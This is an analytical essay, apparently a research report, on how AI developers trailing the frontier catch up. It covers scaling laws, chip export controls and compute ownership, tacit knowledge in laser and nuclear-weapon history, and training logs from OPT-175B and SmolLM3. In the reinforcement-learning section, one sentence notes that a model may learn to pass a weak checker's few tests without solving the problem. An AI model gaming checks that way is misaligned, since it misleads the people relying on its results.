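Better accounts of spending would still leave some doubt, because the share that goes to final runs can be high or low for several reasons. A follower will have a high share whether it skips experiments by choice or can't afford them. A low share might mean that a follower is working to rediscover methods the leader kept secret, or trying to lead in a field of its own, as MiniMax may be in video.

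Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on experiments, and in mid-2026 they trailed the frontier by seven and ten months, respectively. This suggests that followers don't all have to repeat the leader's whole search. But OpenAI's experiments also covered products and basic research that neither company attempted. A fairer test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level, but developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing budgets.

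### Whether a lead in computing power keeps its value

Extra compute improves a model by less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually erase most of the advantage of a large budget. They start from a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. By this formula, a tenfold increase in compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.061, while one from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers it by only 0.030.

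They then compare a leader whose spending grows by a factor g each year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 every time. Both benefit from the same yearly improvement r in chips and algorithms. If A = 1070 and α = 0.155, the gap in loss after t years is:

A × (rᵗC₀)^(−α) − A × ((g × r)ᵗC₀)^(−α)

The gap widens at first because the leader's compute grows faster, then narrows as both models approach the same floor. With the paper's values, r = 3.9 and g = 3.6, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two developers start level. With an older scaling law that has a smaller exponent, the peak comes at about ten years.

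The paper's own evidence is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run had come much closer to the best models on a test of general knowledge. But when the researchers compared models by training compute, using the number of parameters as a rough proxy, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

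Whether more compute still helps can therefore depend on the measure. An engineer who checks an AI model's code every few hours wants as few errors as possible in each stretch, and even a model with less compute will eventually make almost none. If the engineer instead wants to leave the model alone for as long as possible, a model with more compute will always be more useful. Both measures reflect the same underlying skill. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε, the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.7/ε steps, so halving a tiny error rate doubles the length of the task.

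Under the scaling law above, halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit, and its scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A follower that always had a tenth of the leader's effective compute would therefore stay about the same number of points behind, while one whose compute budget never grew would fall further behind.

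The danger from a capability often depends on whether a model has reached a certain threshold. Once a cheap model can reliably help someone exploit a known software flaw, the existence of a better model matters less. But attackers may always benefit from a model that can hit more targets or better outwit an active defender. Fogelson and colleagues note that even on measures where the gap in capability eventually closes, it can widen for years first.

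### Innovations that pay more at larger scale

The formulas so far use the same r for leader and follower, which may be too favorable to the follower. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing them one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the inventions changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

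The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs (the type of network that Transformers replaced) at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023 (the largest used far more), the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than from a decade of better chips.

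This is a serious problem for the hobbyist with $1,000, but a smaller one for companies like Moonshot. In the figures above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If that held at larger scales, an invention as important as the Transformer would help a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute about 2.6 times less than it helped the leader, and the gap would be smaller for most other inventions.

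The evidence also comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and has to be extrapolated across several orders of magnitude to reach 2023. The experiments left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects have contributed much of the recent progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used published results rather than new experiments, had found that changes in how steeply models improve with scale contributed very little.

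*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to those scales because their computing budgets were growing. If so, developers with few chips might find different improvements that suit their own budgets. DeepSeek's work on attention and reinforcement learning may be an example.

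The scale of experiments also affects who can discover a new method. A method that helps only in large models may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small trial. A follower with little computing power for experiments could test it, see no benefit and drop it. It would gain a lot from learning that the method had worked for a leader.

### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third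 of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Individual developers differ at least as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that an American advantage of about 16-fold in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cancels roughly half of that lead. In the formula above, 13 months corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, which is near the cautious end of the table. Copied methods and efficient engineering might explain some of what the institute attributes to distillation.

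The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through foreign affiliates a year later, and many turned to renting chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department restricted renting as well on November 16, 2026, and data centres outside the United States now need a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

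Estimates of the share of China's computing power that comes from rented chips range from a fifth to nearly a third. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the lower figure, but puts the share at a third for the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. The six months in the title refer to computing power, and the effect on capability could be smaller. By the formula, a one-time loss of a third of a developer's compute would add only one or two months to its lag. If the rule also kept Chinese budgets from growing while American ones kept rising, the lag would lengthen every year.

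The loss will affect some developers more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they have other income, whereas Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax depend on new releases to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and it isn't yet clear how strictly the department will enforce the rule.

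Chinese chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's processors. Until now, the leading Chinese developers have relied on Nvidia for the most demanding early stages of training. If V5 succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that a follower can train near the frontier mainly on chips that Washington can't withhold.

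## Tacit knowledge, and what it did to the spread of lasers and nuclear weapons

A follower with enough chips still has to know how to use them. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist in mid-20th-century Britain, thought that nobody could learn a science entirely from documents, because "we can know more than we can tell". His motive was partly political. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan research, and he argued that officials could never have the personal knowledge that research depends on. Sociologists later used his idea to explain why laboratories often can't reproduce a rival's work from its written instructions.

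### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort. For example, an expert may leave out a crucial fact because it doesn't occur to them that a learner needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf can acceptably vary takes someone who shares the group's standards.

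Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he sees no way yet to spell out the third. Most skilled work involves all three.

Collins also counts deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that a secret looks the same to a learner as other knowledge of this kind, because the learner has to get the missing fact from someone who knows it. For the spread of technology, though, it helps to separate secrets from tacit knowledge. A secret recipe spreads if a company publishes it or a spy steals the file, but the file won't contain anything its writers could not put into words or never thought to mention. Other people have to learn that through practice or from someone who already has the skill.

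### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

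Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser. Of the 12 transfers of information he mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

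Some of what the papers left out was simple. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not where to put them. Collins says in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from the diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

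The experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory could not machine them that precisely, and Collins thought it might have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. A second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

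Scientists also withheld information on purpose. One told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The study can't separate the effect of such secrecy from the effect of tacit knowledge, and Collins later wrote that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but hadn't been. The study is therefore good evidence that the existing papers were not enough, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written better ones. One later article was far more detailed and even gave the manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

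Collins chose a new, experimental field partly because the effect of tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so it may be smaller elsewhere. The delay was also fairly short, since seven British laboratories were working on the laser within 18 months of the first news. Companies then began selling finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. In an extreme case, Western scientists did not repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after it was made. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of that delay to tacit knowledge.

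### Whether nuclear weapons could be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), disputed the usual view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics will always be in textbooks. They argued that designing a bomb also takes practical judgement, which dies with the designers unless they train successors. If everyone stopped designing bombs for two generations or so, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work even if they had all the documents.

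The first evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics was mostly sound, but building a working device raised many engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

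A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Spinardi, gives a longer account based on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but even these left out some of the physics. Designers considered a prediction of explosive power fairly good if it came within 25% of the measured value. Experienced designers had to judge when to trust the programs, and they said a new colleague took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and given up. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

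There is some evidence that such judgement can fade. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. Those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs. When testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected some weapons.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had an interest in saying that their judgement was irreplaceable. But MacKenzie found that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computing specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend their programs.

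The last part of the argument is that other countries could not easily copy the American bomb, even with detailed information about it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it but still had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments. The more than 20 people Britain had sent to Los Alamos wrote down what they remembered, but British engineers ran into so many practical problems that their finished bomb differed from the American one.

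| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Contact with an earlier successful team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | Apparently not |

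None of the later programmes was faster than the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. We can't tell from the dates how much of the time went on acquiring tacit knowledge, because each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and the countries differed in how much money they spent and how urgently they worked. Personal contact gave no obvious advantage either, since Britain had it but took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents.

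### The evidence on the other side

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. They could communicate with the organisers only in writing, so that the organisers' facial expressions could not give anything away. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they finished a design on paper in about three years. Unlike the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb could be built and could read two decades of published research.

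The quality of the design is still partly secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the laboratory's own reviewers thought the physicists were too confident in their predicted yield. He found no firm evidence that the design would have worked as intended. In documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025, the experiment's organiser calls it a success and a State Department notice calls the design workable. These statements are some evidence against Wellerstein's assessment, but the documents don't include the figures needed to check these claims.

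Even a complete success would leave much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument standing, since the physicists never had to build anything. They also assumed that their imaginary country had the necessary laboratories and factories. The experiment does suggest that, with enough published research, talented newcomers can get through the design stage without a teacher. (The organiser doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.)

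The record of first tests also fits poorly with a strong version of the argument. As MacKenzie acknowledges, the next five countries to test a nuclear device (the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India) all seem to have succeeded at the first attempt. The best-known early failures were American. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled even though it had access to the documents from Los Alamos. Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design, so these failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an old one, although Dennis takes them as an excellent example of what happens without tacit knowledge.

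With the information Fuchs stole and the official American history of the bomb project, the Soviet team felt able to pursue fewer approaches at once, though it still needed hands-on practice. Documents did not always save much time. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a tested bomb design, but Pakistani engineers reportedly still needed several years to master it.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the idea that a technology can be safely forgotten. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude bomb fairly quickly.

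### When tacit knowledge slows copying

Copying is slow when each attempt is expensive or the learner gets little information from it. A nuclear test destroys the instruments nearest to it, and several theories may explain the one result that designers can measure. A laser builder could change a part and try again, but failure could still be hard to diagnose without a working laser to test against. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of someone else's laser, could not work out why it failed, and gave up.

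A shortage of experts also holds learners back, because each expert has limited time to teach. One of the laser's Canadian inventors reckoned that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that the demands on him stopped his own development work throughout. Britain's most advanced laboratory helped the others freely at first but came to find their enquiries a burden.

Skill matters less when a design leaves room for error. The American designers had mostly worked on weapons that were close to not working, where small mistakes could be serious. Older, heavier designs tolerated larger mistakes. If the same is true of other technologies, a follower aiming at last year's level should need less tacit knowledge than a developer trying to surpass it.

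Over time, people also build skill into equipment. In the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", according to Dennis. Laboratories now buy a machine instead. But equipment doesn't always replace skill. Iraq bought much of what it wanted for a nuclear weapon and collected the published research, yet it had no finished design by 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one reason, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

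Ordinary software meets few of the conditions that make copying slow. A programmer can test a change in seconds and often gets an error message that points to the faulty line. Millions of people know how to program, and they can download working examples and study how they work. A copied program is identical to the original, whereas weapons makers could never specify a design completely enough to guarantee that two bombs built from it were the same. Programmers also package their skill in code libraries that others can use without understanding them, much as laboratories use PCR machines.

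Training a large AI model has some of these advantages, since the code is easy to copy and small trial runs give quick feedback. But the final run is too expensive to repeat often, and it may be unclear which of many choices caused a disappointing result. Few people have worked on the largest runs. A follower can often pay to use a leader's model and compare its answers with those of the follower's own model. The comparison will show how far behind the follower's model is, but usually not what went wrong in training it.

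## The know-how needed to train a large model

Anyone can download code for training a language model, and published papers explain the general method. But Tunstall argues in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that the papers leave out most of the decisions that matter. He helped train several models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open-weight models, and he means the choices people make when data, hardware or the training process behaves unexpectedly.

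### Where a training project needs judgement

Choosing the training data is hard because adding more of one kind leaves less room for others. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. An earlier paper had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the data, since code seemed to improve reasoning in general. When the team tried this, the model's scores on English tests dropped significantly, so the team cut the share of code to 10%. Scientific papers can also make small models worse, even though they seem like ideal training material. In earlier projects, the team had tried automated ways of choosing the mixture, but these did no better than careful trial and error.

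Developers can afford only small trials, so they have to judge which results will hold for the full-size model. Moonshot AI tested some of its choices for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on a model with 3 billion. As a rule of thumb, Hugging Face says developers can reject a change that hurts a small model, but should run longer tests on one that helps before trusting it. Rejecting changes this way is risky, since some methods help only at larger scale. Hugging Face itself warns that a very small model may struggle with a mix of languages that a larger one could handle.

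The second half has better support. Hugging Face found that two newer optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights) beat the standard one in trials with 1 billion parameters, but training broke down more often with them at 3 billion, so it went back to the standard optimiser. It suspects that a bug it found later may have caused the breakdowns. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of one of the two, so the method can work at a far larger scale.

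During a training run, engineers watch the loss, which should fall steadily. In large runs it sometimes jumps. It may then recover without help or keep rising until the model is useless, and the engineers have to judge which is happening while the chips cost money. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, summarises a Google researcher's talk about PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The jumps seemed to come from particular batches of data, so the engineers went back to an earlier point, skipped a few batches and carried on. The public log of *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a much smaller model, shows many brief jumps. Its developers didn't intervene because the loss always recovered, and they later blamed the jumps on an unlucky random choice of starting weights.

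A large run also needs thousands of chips to work in step, so a fault in one can stop them all. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3* counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one about every three hours. Engineers therefore save the state of the run at intervals, as a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. Suppose that saving takes s seconds, failures come every M seconds on average, and the team saves every T seconds. As long as the losses are small, the share of time lost, leaving out the restart itself, is about:

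s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work the team must repeat after a failure. The total is lowest when T = √(2sM). If each save stops the run for 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 13 minutes, and the team loses about 7% of its time. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of a million chips would have a failure every three minutes. With 30-second saves, a run on that cluster would lose around half its time. Cutting each save to one second would reduce the loss to about a tenth, so the problem looks soluble with faster saves.

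Reinforcement learning requires tasks of the right difficulty. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If they all fail or all succeed, it learns nothing from that task. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, which wastes most of the computing power. With a 50% chance, eight attempts almost always include both successes and failures. As the model improves, engineers have to supply harder tasks. They also need a checker that the model can't fool. If the checker only runs a few tests on a program, for example, the model may learn to pass those tests without solving the problem.

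### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

The best-studied attempt to reproduce a leading model is OPT-175B, which Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in late May 2020, and 23 months later Meta published OPT-175B. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. With failed attempts and earlier experiments included, he put the cost of computing at $49 million for GPT-3 (with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B. The core team had about 25 people for GPT-3 and about 11 for OPT-175B. In the projects he studied, about 40% of the team worked mainly on infrastructure, the hardware and software that keep a training run going.

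Better chips explain most of the fall in the cost of the final run. Meta's chips could do up to six times as much work as the ones OpenAI had used, at a similar rental price. If Meta had also saved money by skipping experiments, its total cost should have been a smaller multiple of the cost of its final run than OpenAI's was. Cottier estimates that the multiple was about 4 for OpenAI and 3.5 for Meta, but the estimates are too rough to show whether this small difference is real.

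Meta's project took about three months, and most of the 23 months had passed before it began, so the 23 months don't measure how long Meta needed to learn how to train such a model. According to the reference page *OPT-175B*, training ran from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022. DeepMind took only seven months to produce Gopher and Google took about 18 to produce PaLM, both of which were better than GPT-3. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips but were not yet convinced that such a large model would be useful. DeepMind seems to have been closer to being convinced when GPT-3 appeared.

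OPT-175B may not have fully matched GPT-3 either. In Meta's tests, the two were about equal on average when given only a question, but OPT-175B fell behind when the prompt also contained worked examples. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication. After readers told him that people who used the model found it much worse than GPT-3, he wrote that he probably would no longer count it as one.

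### What went wrong in the OPT run

Meta released the team's 114-page logbook along with OPT-175B so that other researchers could build on the work more easily, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Connor Leahy, a founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no precedent for the logbook's release.

Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months, according to Teague's notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, who worked on the project. (Cottier's figure of 11 people includes those who evaluated the model.) They calculated that training would take 33 days, which left about two months to prepare. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. Some of these runs were useless because of a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the network across several chips, as the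 course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* explain. The team meant the eleventh run to be the real one, but it was so unstable that they abandoned it and began a twelfth with different settings.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems that followed. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines. When the loss rose out of control, the engineers went back to a checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Choosing the checkpoint took some skill, and they learned to look for one where a scaling factor in the arithmetic was still healthy and after which the signals in the last layer would shrink instead of growing. They also tried a simpler optimiser partway through the run, but progress soon stalled and they switched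 back.

Some of this trouble was probably avoidable. The team stored numbers in FP16, a 16-bit format with a range so narrow that very small numbers can turn into zero. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much wider range with less precision. Teague's notes describe the failure to use it as an oversight, and an audience member remarked that FP16's instability seemed to be known already. One conversation might have saved the team weeks, just as the laser builders could have learned a fact they lacked from a neighbouring laboratory.

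Bauer, Bode and colleagues calculate from the logbook that errors took up 18 of the run's 54 days. The team estimated that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so 18 days would cost about $1.1 million.

### How know-how saves computing power

Cottier used a simple model to show how a skilled team can get by with a smaller budget:

B = K × Q × P × D / U

B is the computing budget and Q is the number of operations in the final run. P is the list price of an operation on a rented chip working at full speed, and D is the fraction of that price the developer pays, which is lower if the developer owns the hardware. U is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the team achieves. K is the total compute as a multiple of the final run's compute. Experienced people need fewer trial runs, which lowers K, and keep the chips busier, which raises U.

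For GPT-3, Q × P is about $0.8 million at 2022 prices. The table shows the budget the formula implies for three of Cottier's examples.

| Team | K | U | D | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up whose four engineers each have a year's experience of such models | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

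Allowing for the model's crudeness, Cottier concluded that anyone trying to replicate GPT-3 for about $2 million would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, the four people in the last row could have done it, because they could have afforded more failed runs and less efficient ones. His 90% ranges for the two budgets, $0.5 million to $5 million and $3 million to $30 million, overlap slightly.

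The last team needs almost nine times the budget of the first, but know-how explains only part of the difference. The leading laboratory runs fewer trials, which cuts its costs by a factor of 2.5, and keeps its chips busier, which cuts them by a further factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of about 4. The remaining factor of 2 comes from cheaper hardware, which a newcomer with enough money could also buy.

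These values of K and U are Cottier's judgements, and at least one may be too pessimistic about small teams. EleutherAI reported a U of 38% for its GPT-NeoX model, though two people did most of the work on it. The formula also can't describe a team with no experience, because such a team might spend any amount on trial runs without finding out why the runs fail.

### What developers have since written down

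Much of what the OPT team had to work out is now routine. Automated systems recovered from about 99% of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, and bfloat16 is a standard choice. Imbue, a small company that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own cluster, published a guide that runs from installing the operating system to automatic error recovery. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches fault-tolerant training to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, Hugging Face ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 chips for another free manual, so readers get the results without paying for the experiments.

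Hugging Face now thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3. Its own accounts also suggest that a proven recipe saves a lot of experimenting. Pretraining SmolLM3 took 437,760 chip-hours, of which the main run used 276,480. Dividing the total by the main run gives a K of about 1.6 in Cottier's formula, compared with 3.5 for OPT-175B. The true figure is higher, because the team reused datasets and methods from its earlier projects, whose experiments are not in the total.

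Developers still make the old mistakes despite the manuals. Within hours of starting the SmolLM3 training run, the team saw training speed drop sharply. Part of the cause was a data-loading program, which built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. In short trials, the index had been too small to cause a problem. The team replaced the program with one from an earlier project and restarted the run.

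After a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than the company's previous model had at the same stage, although it was almost twice the size. The cause was a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, where the OPT team had also found one in 2021. Chips that shared a layer had all started from the same random numbers, when each should have had its own. The loss had looked normal throughout, and the team noticed the problem only because it had kept checkpoints of the earlier model for comparison. It found the bug within a day because it had already tested almost everything else, and then restarted training from the beginning.

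The team had already trained several models, and the bug was in its own software. A written warning about tensor parallelism can prompt engineers to test that code, but they still have to work out what is wrong with it. According to the playbook, training is learned by doing, and a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

Larger projects and the use of reinforcement learning have made other problems worse. Recovery procedures that suit 16,000 chips would waste too much time on a million. EngGPT2's developers found that reinforcement learning is harder to run efficiently than pretraining. If a task takes an agent hours, the model may get only one score at the end of each attempt, so engineers learn slowly whether the task was any good. Mistakes in the algorithm are also easy to make, and Hugging Face warns that a tiny one can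 waste days of computing.

### Whether the frontier demands more know-how

A team at the frontier more often has to invent its own fixes, because it may run into problems that nobody has solved. Zhang said that the hardest problems in the OPT project came with scale, and that many were difficult to reproduce in smaller runs. SmolLM3's indexing problem, by contrast, was already known in the field, though new to the team, and the engineers could fix it by copying a program that already worked. But size alone does not determine how hard a run will be. The OPT team's 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable in training than its 175-billion-parameter model.

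Failures also cost more at the frontier. The restart and debugging of SmolLM3 used 46,080 chip-hours, which would cost about $70,000 to $140,000 at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under the assumptions used earlier for K2-Horizon, a run as large as Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's to have been would cost roughly $80 million to $380 million. Losing the equivalent of one-sixth of the main run, as the SmolLM3 team did, would waste $13 million to $63 million. Few people can have practised on runs that expensive, and most of those who have did so at a handful of companies.

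Followers can also start from a design that works. Alibaba began its first Qwen models from Meta's Llama design, and Moonshot began Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. Followers can use distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, but a leader has no stronger model to use. According to Hugging Face, the lack of a stronger model was one reason DeepSeek skipped the usual demonstrations when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and went straight to reinforcement learning.

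Leading developers can compare a new model with their previous one at every stage, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3, and they have complete records of what went wrong last time. For them, the next model may be only a modest step. A newcomer that tried to start at the frontier would lack those records, and public logbooks mostly describe smaller or older models.

Team sizes fit the claim that reaching a given level of capability takes less know-how over time. GPT-3 took a core team of about 25 in 2020, its imitator took 11, and by 2025 Hugging Face thought two or three people could pretrain a considerably better model. These numbers aren't fully comparable, since the last covers only pretraining and assumes the people are good at it. SmolLM3 is also a very small model, so its low experiment costs may be a poor guide to what a company like Moonshot has to spend.

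There is therefore better evidence that training a model behind the frontier now takes less know-how than there is for any particular size of gap. But even far behind the frontier, an experienced team with a tested recipe lost a trillion tokens of training to a single bug, which a company without such a team might not have noticed.

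## How much compute and how much know-how explain

OPT-175B and SmolLM3 show that know-how can save computing power, but two projects can't show how much it saves across the industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute dominates at the frontier, while technique matters more below it, where developers find ways to use less compute to reach levels that others have already passed.

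### The regression

The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and adjusted them for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation to the data:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of model i as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. The terms on the right divide the log-odds into parts:

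- β₀ is a constant.
- cᵢ is the model's training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and β is the gain from ten times as much of it.
- δₜ is the period effect, or shared progress: how much better models from period t do than models from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute.
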